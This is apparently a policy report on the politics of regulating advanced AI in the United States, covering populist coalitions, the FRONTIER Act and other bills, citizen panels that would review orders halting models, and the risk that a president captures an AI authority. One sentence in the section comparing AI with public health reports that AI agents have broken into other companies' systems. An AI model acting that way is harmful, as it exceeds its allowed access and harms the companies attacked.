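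Public First's funding also creates a problem for the alliance, because the largest campaign for AI safety depends heavily on a company that an AI authority would regulate. Populists who already suspect that the laboratories want to write their own rules can cite the campaign's donors as evidence.

### Rules that need little judgment

The coalition's proposals differ in how much discretion they leave to those who enforce them. An inspector with a meter could enforce a 25-megawatt limit, though some critics, according to National Law Review, think even this is difficult to measure. A body that may halt any model it considers too dangerous would need experts whose judgment other people accept.

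| Proposal | Main backers | Who would exercise judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power limits for data centers | Local voters | Hardly anyone, once the limit is set |
| Ban on AI companions for minors | Hawley and 12 cosponsors from both parties | Few officials, though someone must define a companion |
| Liability for reckless AI agents | Hawley | Judges and juries |
| Presidential action on AI | Bannon | The president |
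| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | Whoever decides which systems count |
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Commerce Department officials and outside assessors |

The Frontier Act would give experts the largest role, but its sponsors are not populists. It would let an official license independent assessors and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

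The ban on superintelligence would be hard to apply without experts, although it looks like a fixed rule. Sanders introduced it with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the House progressives. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes the banned systems as those that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. No instrument can measure these abilities the way a meter measures electricity. Someone would have to run tests, interpret the results and decide whether the ban applies, perhaps before the system is finished. The bill would give much of this work to a new federal department.

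Bannon rejects legislation altogether because he thinks Congress would take too long over such a complicated subject (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). He would rather pressure Trump to act alone. That approach fits his view of populism as "the manifestation of the sovereign will of the people" (Chung and Steele, 2025, *An Interview with Steve Bannon*). In the same interview, he praised the activists who had spent years attacking USAID.

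### Hawley's changing plans for a regulator

Hawley has worked on regulating technology companies for longer than most of the coalition. *Overhauling the Federal Trade Commission* (2020), his office's first plan, would have given the FTC more power but less independence. It would have moved the agency into the Justice Department and replaced its five commissioners with one director, who would have answered to the associate attorney general and needed Senate confirmation every five years. The plan said that "the experiment with insulated, unaccountable enforcement officials has not worked".

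Hawley complained that the FTC had been too gentle. It had let Google and Facebook buy hundreds of companies without trying to stop any, and many senior officials had left to work for the firms they had policed. So he also wanted fines for first offenses, new powers over data and a ban of perhaps two years on former officials taking jobs with very large companies. The Open Markets Institute's *Sen. Josh Hawley’s Plan to Reorganize the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)* also opposed monopoly but objected that his proposed merger would leave one federal antitrust agency where Congress had wanted two.

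Hawley wanted more regulation but opposed insulating regulators from political control, because he thought that commissioners who answered to nobody had drifted toward the industry. His remedy, a director who answers to the president, is also risky because a president who is friendly with a company could tell the director to leave it alone.

Hawley later moved away from this view. In September 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, proposed that an independent oversight body license advanced AI models. Two years later they introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would put its testing program in the Energy Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at will.

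The bill covers any system that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Its developer would have to join the program and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. Releasing a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. However, the bill does not require the model to pass the tests. A company that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly on them, and Congress would learn of the result.

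Congress would also keep most of the important decisions. The secretary could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. Within 360 days, the secretary would recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly including a new agency, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The text directs the secretary only to develop options, one of which is nationalization, contrary to Reason's claim that the department could nationalize a dangerous technology.

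Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the Energy Department has powerful computers and experience with secret research, but that some critics would question putting approvals there rather than in an independent commission. The design avoids one cause of resentment, since elected politicians could change or end the program. But it offers little protection against capture by the president, who could appoint a secretary willing to suppress an unwelcome finding.

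Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote in September 2026, according to Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By the end of that month Hawley was putting more weight on lawsuits. He announced a bill to make companies and users pay for damage by recklessly designed or deployed AI agents, with criminal penalties in some cases, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. If it passed, a hospital whose emergency room lost its computers to such an agent could sue without waiting for a regulator. But lawsuits mostly come after the harm, and they would be of little use after a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

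### The case that the coalition would defend a regulator

A regulator backed by this coalition would have supporters in both parties, which the CDC lacked by 2021. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Pew survey in which nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats said they were more worried than excited about AI. In a Gallup poll, 80 percent of adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. In September 2026, 64 percent of respondents told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast".

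The coalition also includes unions, churches, parents and state attorneys general, who have their own members and do not depend on one party's leaders. Carpenter thinks this kind of varied support protects an agency. Politicians have also now seen candidates lose votes over the issue, or at least believe they have. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, who expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than the industry's money.

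British evidence suggests that people with populist views are especially worried about AI. Artificial Futures' essay *Artificial Debates* cites a survey that grouped nearly 3,000 adults by attitude. In one group, the "Alarmed Populists", 97 percent were concerned about AI and 89 percent thought it was moving too fast. Across the whole sample, 85 percent wanted stronger laws.

None of these polls measured whether people who want stronger laws would also accept an expert body that voters cannot overrule. The Maryland survey suggests that many Americans would accept an expert body if it answered to Congress, but Republicans were evenly split over the FTC, the agency closest to a technology regulator.

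### The case that the coalition would turn on one

The same essay predicts that some politician will build a movement around banning AI outright. A ban is easier to explain than a testing standard, and the industry has never given the public a good reason for building something it calls dangerous. Such a movement would have little use for a licensing body, since licensing would still permit some AI.

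Suppose an authority tests a new model, finds that it cannot help anyone build a weapon, and approves it. A truck driver who loses his job to the model will not care that it passed the test. A mother who wants chatbots kept away from her son may ask why the government licensed one. Each could reasonably conclude that the authority works for the companies, even if it did what the law required.

AI experts also tend to be more hopeful about AI than the public is. In paired surveys cited in the essay, 47 percent of AI experts but only 11 percent of the public were more excited than concerned. This reverses the conflict in Gratton and Lee's model, where experts are too eager to act. Here the public might want to fire experts for not acting enough. The gap would shrink if the authority mainly attracted specialists who worry about AI, but then its industry critics would have the stronger case.

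Suspicion of AI companies would make this worse. At the Pro-Human Assembly, Bannon accused them of using the crisis to create "a moat, a cartel". Hawley has opposed letting them write the regulations or exempting them from antitrust law. An authority that hired engineers from Anthropic or OpenAI would gain people who know how the models work, but it would also confirm both men's suspicions of the companies.

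Some conservatives distrust regulators and companies about equally. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a writer who shares Sanders's fears worries that new rules would copy the European Union's or build political goals into AI systems. The two sides would therefore probably clash over speech. According to Reason, Democratic bills tend to target misuse such as deepfakes. A regulator that ordered companies to remove deepfakes could look like a censor to Blackburn's "conservatives".

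Sanders seems more willing than Bannon to trust experts, since he wants the country's most knowledgeable scientists to develop the safety rules. But he also joined Rand Paul in trying to open the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions to audit, so a scientific body that kept its reasons secret could not count on his support either.

### Are technology companies and populists on the same side?

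Fortunato argues in Social Europe that technology companies and populist leaders both see regulators and courts as obstacles. If so, populism is more likely to weaken an AI regulator than to defend it. The companies want to grow quickly and use more data, and the leaders want to act without anyone stopping them. Leaders also use the companies' platforms to reach voters without going through parties or newspapers, so they have another reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

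Trump's government fits this description fairly well, because he prefers to let companies police themselves. Musk spent at least $445 million on the elections, backing Republicans, conservative groups and candidates friendly to AI. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

The companies fit this account less well. In September 2026 Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported slowing AI development, but Trump refused. Anthropic funded a campaign to elect candidates who would regulate it. Musk supported a slowdown but also financed the party least likely to impose one. These companies may want only rules they can help write, as Hawley suspects, but that is different from wanting no regulator.

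Fortunato also says little about populists who do not hold power. Bannon and Hawley are on Trump's side of politics but attack the companies he courts. A populist president depends on donors and wants a strong economy, while a podcast host or a senator can promise to stop the whole industry. If either man became president, the companies might lose White House support, but he would not necessarily back an independent regulator.

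So far the coalition has won mainly by blocking legislation or passing it through ballot initiatives. Creating a federal regulator would require 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. The industry's political committees could stop the bill by keeping just 41 senators opposed.

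## Can citizen participation make an expert body legitimate?

Even if Congress created an AI regulator, the regulator would still need the people hurt by its decisions to accept it. Many reformers expect them to accept it more readily if ordinary citizens take part in its work. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read about citizens' panels that advise parliaments. Such a panel can make an unwelcome decision seem fairer, but mainly to people who distrust politicians, and mainly when the government follows the panel's advice.

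### How participation could affect people who stay at home

Few people can take part in any one exercise, so participation must affect how people who weren't involved see the authority. Suppose an AI authority halts a model that a freelance translator uses every day. She learns that a hundred people chosen by lot heard the evidence, that some of them also relied on the model for work, and that most supported the halt. She still loses income, but she may accept the decision because people like her had a say in it.

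For this to work, the translator has to hear about the panel, see its members as people like herself, and care enough about fair procedure to accept a result she dislikes. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that after several days with experts, panel members think more like experts and less like other citizens, so a citizen who defers to the panel is deferring blindly to people she cannot control. If she is right, the panel has the same legitimacy problem as the agency it is supposed to help.

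Participation takes several forms, which differ in who takes part and whether anyone has to reply to them.

| Form | Who takes part | What they receive | Who must answer them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public comment | Anyone who writes in | The agency's proposal and its reasons | The agency, which in US rulemaking must consider relevant comments |
| Citizen seats on a board | People whom officials usually appoint | The board's papers | The other members, who can outvote them |
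| Minipublic | From about 20 to several hundred people chosen by lot | Expert briefings and time to deliberate | Usually the government that set it up, seldom under a legal duty |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, surveyed before and after | Balanced briefings, small-group discussion and a chance to question experts | Usually nobody, since it measures opinion and makes no recommendation |

A *minipublic* is a group of citizens chosen by lot who study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. Organizers often call the larger ones citizens' assemblies. A minipublic is harder to pack than a board with citizen seats, such as the FDA committees that include patients, because no official picks its members. But someone still has to choose the experts and write the briefings.

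### What public comment did for agencies

Feinstein tested public comment with the same three agency decisions and seven-point legitimacy scale he used to study protected experts. Participants read that the agency had invited comments from anyone interested, spent months considering them, and published a report explaining why it rejected some.

| Decision | Gain over the active control | p-value | Gain over the bare account | p-value |
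| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFPB bans high-interest loans | 0.15 | 0.083 | 0.28 | 0.001 |
| DOT limits truckers' hours | 0.11 | 0.221 | 0.16 | 0.071 |
| EPA relaxes pollution limits | 0.13 | 0.255 | 0.17 | 0.120 |

Public comment's gains over the active control were between 0.07 and 0.10 of a standard deviation, roughly three-fifths of the gain from protecting the experts. None of them had a p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if public comment had no effect, below the conventional threshold of 0.05. When Feinstein pooled the three agencies and allowed for differences between them, the p-value fell to 0.052, and to 0.038 once he also allowed for participants' votes and the president in office. Public comment probably helps a little, but the effect is close to the smallest his study could detect.

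Participants understood that the public had a chance to comment, but they gave the agency little credit for it. In a separate check, reading about public comment raised their ratings of the public's opportunity to take part by about 3.3 points.

They may be right to give it little credit. Feinstein cites research showing that a typical proposed rule attracts between six and 33 comments. A well-known proposal may attract millions, many of them duplicates. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, add that powerful companies flood agencies with comments that imitate grassroots support. They warn that extra steps meant to broaden participation can further advantage those who can afford lawyers and experts.

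Feinstein thinks that stronger forms of participation might do more, and his study could not measure how people feel when they take part themselves.

### Minipublics and the people who lose

Participation matters most to people who dislike the decision, since the winners usually accept it however the government reached it. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 people in Ireland whether the country should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week. To study the losers, they then gave each participant an invented account in which the final decision went against that person's wishes. They randomly varied whether a minipublic had considered the question, which side it took, and whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision.

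Participants rated from 0 to 10 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result. When parliament decided without a minipublic, their ratings averaged about 4.8 for fairness and 5.6 for acceptance.

| Change in the account | Fairness | Acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A minipublic opposed the participant's view, and the final decision followed its advice | +0.96 | +0.58 |
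| A minipublic shared the participant's view, and the final decision overruled it | +0.45 | +0.14, which could be chance |
| Voters decided in a referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

A minipublic helped most when it disagreed with the participant and the government followed its advice. Participants were equally likely to change their opinion of basic income in every version, so persuasion does not seem to explain the effect. When the minipublic agreed with the participant but was overruled, it did little good and no measurable harm, with no clear difference between being overruled by politicians and by voters.

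The gains came from participants with low trust in politicians, while those with high trust responded the same way with or without a minipublic. This is encouraging for an agency at risk of a revolt, since distrustful people are the most likely to join one. However, the sample had too few right-wing voters and too few people with little education or interest in politics. Also, in the account, no party leader attacked the minipublic, and parliament or the voters made the final decision, so it does not show how people would react if unelected experts decided instead.

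Van Dijk and Lefevere (2026), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, found a greater danger in Belgium. In their experiment with 3,102 people, political support was lower when the government did not adopt a minipublic's recommendations than when it held no minipublic. A minipublic tended to raise support when the government fully adopted its recommendations. People in Ireland may be more forgiving because assemblies there helped to bring about legal abortion and same-sex marriage, so they know that governments sometimes act on the recommendations.

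### Do people see themselves in the members?

In March 2019, researchers in Belfast brought together 49 people, broadly representative of Northern Ireland, for a one-day discussion of whether it should stay in the United Kingdom. In a survey later that year, researchers described the event to 1,018 people who had not attended. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated how similar the participants were to them at 6.1 on average, compared with 2.5 for politicians. Each extra point of similarity was associated with about 0.6 points more willingness to accept the group's conclusion, even after accounting for respondents' own views on the union with Britain.

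This is only a correlation, and people may see an assembly's members as similar to themselves because they like the idea of a citizens' assembly. In *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public*, Pow tested the idea by varying how a minipublic in Northern Ireland selected its members, and found that the selection method had no overall effect on the minipublic's perceived legitimacy.

People do seem to care if a panel leans against them. An Irish experiment with 1,308 people in late 2022 used the basic income question again. A minipublic that closely matched the population raised ratings of fairness and acceptance by about 60 percent of a standard deviation. The gain fell by about half when panel members who initially disagreed with the respondent were over-represented by five percentage points, and it disappeared at 20 points.

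If the public is evenly split on a question, a panel of 100 people chosen by a fair lottery has about a 37 percent chance of differing from that split by at least five percentage points. Refusals make the problem worse. For the G1000, a Belgian minipublic, only 3 percent of the people invited agreed to come, and 70 percent of those selected turned up. At those rates, organizers would need nearly 4,800 invitations to fill 100 seats, and people with strong feelings about AI might be the most likely to accept. Organizers could reduce this bias by asking volunteers for their opinions on AI in advance and choosing a group whose views match the population's.

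People also want limits on what a panel can do. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* (Bächtiger) reports identical experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland. Citizens were very reluctant to give minipublics power of their own, and they preferred large panels and recommendations backed by large majorities. People who distrusted politics but trusted their fellow citizens were more supportive of powerful minipublics.

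### Citizens' exercises on AI

Several American governments and civic groups have begun asking citizens about AI. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, lists the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI, the state program Engaged California, and the Alignment Assemblies of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Rose, who worked on public engagement at Meta and is now at IBM, argues that citizens should set values and priorities and experts should work out how to implement them. But he does not report what participants concluded, how their opinions changed, or whether any official acted differently as a result, so his list shows growing interest in these exercises but not whether they work.

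Taiwan is a clearer case of a decision following citizens' advice. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted randomly chosen people, inviting them to discuss online how to deal with false information and AI, and about 450 took part. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says participants wanted platforms to verify who pays for advertisements and to share fraud victims' losses if they fail to. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law imposing similar duties. Fake advertisements using celebrities' faces had already angered people, so the government might have acted anyway, but the exercise gave it specific measures with evident public support.

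Rose also credits Taiwan's digital reforms with raising trust in government from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020. This gives the reforms too much credit, because Taiwan also elected a president from a different party in 2016 and by 2020 was handling the pandemic better than most countries.

AI companies have also run exercises in citizen participation. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll of about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants thought it acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans and draw on past conversations, as long as users knew. These conclusions suited Meta, which was building such chatbots. Rose says that the program has since grown into a consortium of several companies.

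Other exercises changed how a company's models behave, though only a little. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and later added one of the resulting principles, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should respond to contested requests. It compared their views with its own rules, then adopted some of the changes they favored and rejected others.

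Citizen panels run by AI companies can improve a product, but they cannot make a public regulator legitimate, because the company chooses the question and can ignore the answer. A company is also unlikely to ask a panel whether to release a model at all, which is the question that matters most to an authority with the power to halt one.

### A panel that reviews halt orders

An AI authority could give citizens a more definite role by letting a standing panel review its orders to halt a model. One version would work like this:

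1. The authority halts the model immediately and publishes a summary of its reasons.
2. Within a month, a panel of 100 people meets for two weekends. Its members serve for one year. Organizers choose them by lot and match them to the population by age, education, party and views on AI.
3. The panel hears from the authority, the company, people who used the model and outside scientists. An independent office prepares the briefings.
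4. Members vote in secret on whether the evidence justified the halt and whether it should continue.
5. If at least 60 members vote against the authority on either question, it has two weeks to lift the halt or publish a reply to each of the panel's reasons. If it keeps the halt in place, a congressional committee must hold a hearing.

The panel would only advise, and it would need a large majority to force a reply. Both limits fit what people wanted in Bächtiger's experiments. The panel would give the translator a way to challenge a halt without voting for a candidate who promises to abolish the authority.

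The panel meets after the halt, so it can't delay an emergency decision. This matters because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, agencies lose legitimacy both when extra procedure takes years and when they fail to act against obvious harm. But a month without its main product could badly damage a small company, even if the panel later decides the halt was a mistake.

Most people never hear of citizens' panels. Ireland is an exception: about two-thirds of voters had heard of the 2016–2018 Citizens' Assembly, and about half could identify its main features. Even in the experiment by Germann and colleagues, 22 percent of participants could not say afterwards whether the account they had just read included a minipublic. If a panel raises acceptance by 0.58 points among people who hear of it, but only one affected user in five does, average acceptance rises by only 0.12 points. Unlike most agencies,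 an AI authority could reach affected users directly, by requiring the company to show the panel's verdict to everyone who tries to open the halted model.

The law would fix the two questions, so neither the authority nor the company could choose convenient ones. But panel members also could not ask whether the country should license AI models at all. Letting any 30 members add a question would help, though the authority might reasonably object if the panel began to write policy.

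A government can easily drop a citizen panel's proposals. France's government rejected 53 percent of its climate convention's proposals and weakened or changed another 37 percent. A duty to reply makes ignoring a panel more embarrassing but doesn't prevent it. If the panel upholds a halt, the translator is in the position that produced the largest gains from a minipublic in Ireland. If the panel sides with her and the authority overrules it, she is in the position that reduced support in Belgium. An authority that expects to overrule its panel often might therefore be better off without one.

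**Secret evidence.** The authority could not publish a test showing how a model helps someone make a weapon. Jurors in American trials can see classified evidence without a security clearance, so secrecy need not exclude citizens completely. Twelve members, again chosen by lot, could read the secret file and tell the others whether the public summary is accurate. They would need to see the test results but not the instructions for the weapon. This only partly answers the objection, because the other 88 members would have to trust the twelve. A politician who already accuses officials of hiding the truth would be unlikely to accept their word.

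A panel could also make the authority more vulnerable by exposing its mistakes, as a modest increase in transparency did to the experts in Gratton and Lee's model. To avoid this, the panel's review would have to be strict enough that the authority stopped ordering halts on weak evidence.

One obvious gap in the design is that it covers halts but not decisions to leave a model on the market, although many Americans worry more that AI is moving too fast than that regulators will stop it. The law could let a petition with, say, 50,000 signatures start the same review of a model that the authority had allowed. Otherwise, people who thought the authority had done too little could not take their case to the panel.

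## How the argument applies to an authority over advanced AI

A citizens' panel could review orders to halt AI models only if a law allowed someone to issue them. Two federal bills would allow this, but both would give the power to a member of the president's cabinet. Neither would create an insulated authority, so under either bill a president could capture the body in charge without first needing a public revolt.

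### What the bills would create

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House in July. It covers AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and asks more of larger developers:

- Any developer of such a model must publish a report on it and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor to check that it follows the plan.
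- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed private assessor, who judges at least every six months whether the plan is good enough.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license the assessors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the office's only basis in the bill is one line in the definitions. That line lets the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary. The bill gives the post no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so the secretary could probably fire the under secretary at will.

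Only the commerce secretary could suspend a model. He would have to consult the under secretary but would not need the under secretary's agreement. He could act against an "imminent catastrophic risk", which roughly means a present or impending danger that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. Her version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes concerns who can dismiss officials.

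The Sanders–Casar bill is far more ambitious. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of their proposal, describes a new cabinet-level agency that would monitor advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies would need its approval before deploying advanced AI. A board of experts would only advise. The sponsors had narrowed their definition of superintelligence by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. The summary covered systems that match or exceed human abilities across most domains, while the definition reported in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* covers only systems that exceed them.

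This bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new department had rules in place. Leaving an agency's seats empty normally stops it from regulating anyone, but here it would prolong the pause. A hostile president would have to find another way around the law, such as telling the Justice Department not to enforce it.

States can require outside checks that no president controls. The Los Angeles Times reports that California has a law calling for independent oversight of AI companies, and that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to implement it faster. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends this in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* as a way to avoid a patchwork of rules. Trahan's version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

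| Proposal | Who could halt a model | Who could dismiss that person | What outside experts do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | The president, at will | Assess the largest developers under a license that the under secretary can revoke |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Head of the new department | The president, at will | Advise |
| State oversight laws | State officials or courts, where the law allows it | The governor or voters, but never the president | Check companies' safety practices |

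The FRONTIER Act has none of the usual devices for insulating an agency's leaders. Its fees cover only the cost of registering developers, so the under secretary would depend on Congress for the rest of the budget. Trump is unlikely to sign a bill that reduces his control. From January, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 House members, so overriding a veto would require the votes of about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

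### Whom people trust to govern AI

Americans seem to prefer independent experts to the government or AI companies. Rose cites a survey in which people trusted independent experts most to set limits on AI. Democrats and independents had significantly less faith in the federal government than Republicans did, probably because Republicans controlled it. In the 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent wanted safety rules, about seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI systems, and fewer wanted the government or the companies to test them.

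In August 2024, Pew found that 62 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In spring 2025, Pew found that 44 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. Fifty-four percent of Republicans trusted it, compared with 36 percent of Democrats.

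The two Pew questions differ too much to show a trend. But the party gap in 2025 is consistent with how support for the CDC changed under Trump, when it gained Republican supporters and lost Democratic ones. Support for a regulator under a cabinet secretary would probably shift in the same way. The preference for "independent experts" may also be fragile, because nobody told respondents who would appoint these experts or that the experts might switch off a product people use.

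### A halt on secret evidence

Suppose government testers find that a model used by 40 million Americans at work can help someone design a dangerous virus. Publishing the test would show others how to do it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary's order would follow this timetable:

1. **Day 0.** The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the company receives it. He can skip the usual warning if he decides there is no time for one.
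2. **Day 3.** By now, four congressional committees must have the order and his preliminary reasons, with any secrets in a classified annex.
3. **Day 10.** This is the company's last chance to request a hearing, at which it can see the information he relied on.
4. **Day 40.** If the company waited until day 10 to request a hearing, the secretary must decide the case by now.
5. **Day 45.** The provisional order expires unless he has replaced it with a final one, which lasts 90 days and which he can renew.

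The secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Until he issues a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims. Users could therefore lose the model for six weeks without any official explanation. They would hear mostly from the company, which would have seen the evidence and would have a strong incentive to dispute it.

After the halt, nothing happens, which people should expect whether the halt worked or the AI model was harmless. A voter who at first saw a 40 percent chance of real danger therefore has no reason to change her mind. In Gratton and Lee's model, if experienced staff have an effectiveness of 0.3, she dismisses them only when she puts that chance below 35 percent, so she keeps them.

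Suppose a foreign company releases a similar AI model, and a year passes without a disaster. If a dangerous model has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster within a year, the voter's estimate that the experts were right falls to 25 percent (0.2 divided by 0.8), and she now wants them gone. A 25 percent risk of a deadly epidemic could easily justify the halt, but the voter in Gratton and Lee's model treats a needless halt and a missed emergency as equally bad. Real voters might be more patient if they understood how bad the disaster could be, but the authority would have to convince them without showing its evidence.

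### Would AI provoke more revolt than public health?

Gratton and Lee's five quantities suggest that an AI authority would start in a weaker position than the CDC did before the pandemic, though some of the five favor the AI authority.

An AI authority would probably be less competent than a public health agency. Epidemiologists have studied outbreaks for well over a century, while tests for dangerous AI abilities are only a few years old. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Experts who do not trust their own findings that a model is safe will order more needless halts, which makes a backlash more likely. Unlike epidemiologists, who cannot rerun an epidemic, AI testers do have the advantage that they can repeat a test on the same model.

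A new AI authority would also be more likely to face a revolt at first because it would not yet have shown its effectiveness, meaning the value of its experienced staff to the public. The CDC had spent decades before 2020 tracing food poisoning and advising doctors on vaccines. The AI authority would have no such record, so voters would lose little they could see by replacing its staff. Early warnings to hospitals and power companies could help it build that record.

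The effect of hawkishness depends on who decides. Safety researchers with secure government jobs might, like health officials, fear a missed disaster much more than a needless halt. Under the FRONTIER Act, a commerce secretary would also worry about business and a president who dislikes regulation, so the government is more likely to act too late. The public is fairly hawkish, since most Americans think AI is developing too fast. This makes a revolt over a needless halt less likely than it was over school closures, except among people who depend on the halted model.

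The frequency of threats is harder to compare. AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic. If voters think real emergencies are rare, they will doubt each new alarm more. In the earlier example, where threats occur in 40 percent of periods, voters who have learned nothing dismiss the experts on suspicion if effectiveness is below 0.2. If threats occur in 35 percent of periods, that cut-off rises to 0.3. A run of false alarms would therefore be more dangerous for an AI authority than for a health agency that deals with outbreaks every year.

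Transparency would be lower for an AI authority than in public health, where anyone can follow the number of deaths. In the informed populism example, reducing the chance that voters learn the truth from 35 to 10 percent lowers removals from 19 to about 5 percent of periods. But low transparency also makes the experts less careful, and it would not protect an authority whose effectiveness was so low that voters dismissed its staff on suspicion. A new AI authority could easily be in that position.

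### Four designs

Legislators could give the power to an ordinary department, a commission, private auditors or a mixture of state and federal bodies.

| Design | Resistance to seizure | Public consent | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary department | Low, because the president can replace its head | Voters know whom to blame, but trust follows party | High |
| Multi-member commission | Low since *Slaughter*, unless courts allow new protections | Many people favor independence if Congress keeps oversight | Low, unless one member can act first |
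| Licensed private auditors | Moderate, because the president cannot fire them directly | People like independent experts but did not elect these | Fast warnings, but no power to halt |
| Powers spread over states and federal bodies | High, because no single official controls them all | Voters can influence their own state's rules | Uneven |

A president who wanted to control private auditors could do it through their licenses. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to revoke an assessor's license if new technology makes its methods obsolete, and someone looking for an excuse could interpret that requirement too broadly. AI developers are a more obvious danger, because each chooses its own assessor and may prefer a lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly GAO report on how independent the assessors are.

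Private assessors also have a problem of consent. Under the bill, they judge whether a company has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is a question of values as well as engineering. The bill also exempts their reports from freedom of information requests and protects them from almost all lawsuits if a disaster follows. People harmed by a model an assessor had approved would have good reason to resent these arrangements.

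Spreading power makes it harder to suppress a warning. Suppose three bodies receive the same finding and act independently. If each has a 30 percent chance of burying it, the chance that all three do is less than 3 percent. But if each also has a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 27 percent. This is a good reason to share information widely but limit the number of officials who can halt a model.

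The FRONTIER Act already does some of this. State attorneys general can ask to receive the assessors' reports and can sue companies that break the bill's audit rules, but only the commerce secretary can order a halt. This division does better on the three tests than any single body would, because the secretary can act quickly and officials he cannot fire can learn about the danger. Its weakness is that nobody can make the secretary order a halt.

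### The authority as a prize

A body strong enough to stop AI laboratories would be worth capturing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a president could tell the commerce secretary to suspend the main model of a company he disliked, and replace the secretary if he refused. The provisional order could last 45 days. In that time, a company that earned $40 billion a year from the model would lose about $5 billion in sales, and its customers might move to a competitor the president preferred. He might never need to issue the order, because the threat alone could make companies do what he wanted.

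The Sanders–Casar department would be more valuable to capture. A president who controlled it could reject a rival's system or approve a donor's dangerous one. For violations, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. People who fear that AI will concentrate power have reason to fear that this department could do the same.

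Supporters of an authority can reply that presidents already have power over AI companies and use it without clear rules. According to Lau and colleagues, Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, and the board brought him back within eleven days under pressure from Trump and Vance. No AI law gave them a role in choosing him. The FRONTIER Act would at least require written reasons for a final halt and let a court review it. It would also bar the president from using any other means to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

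This reply is convincing for a narrow emergency power with deadlines, but much less so for a department that must approve every advanced system. Placing the emergency power in the Commerce Department, as proposed, is also a worry. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, though his department says it handled the case properly. Moving the power to a commission would not help much while the president can fire the commissioners.

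An official whose narrow power applies only when a catastrophe is imminent may act too late. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. That could prevent some of the sudden halts that anger users, but it would also give a captured regulator more ways to harass companies.

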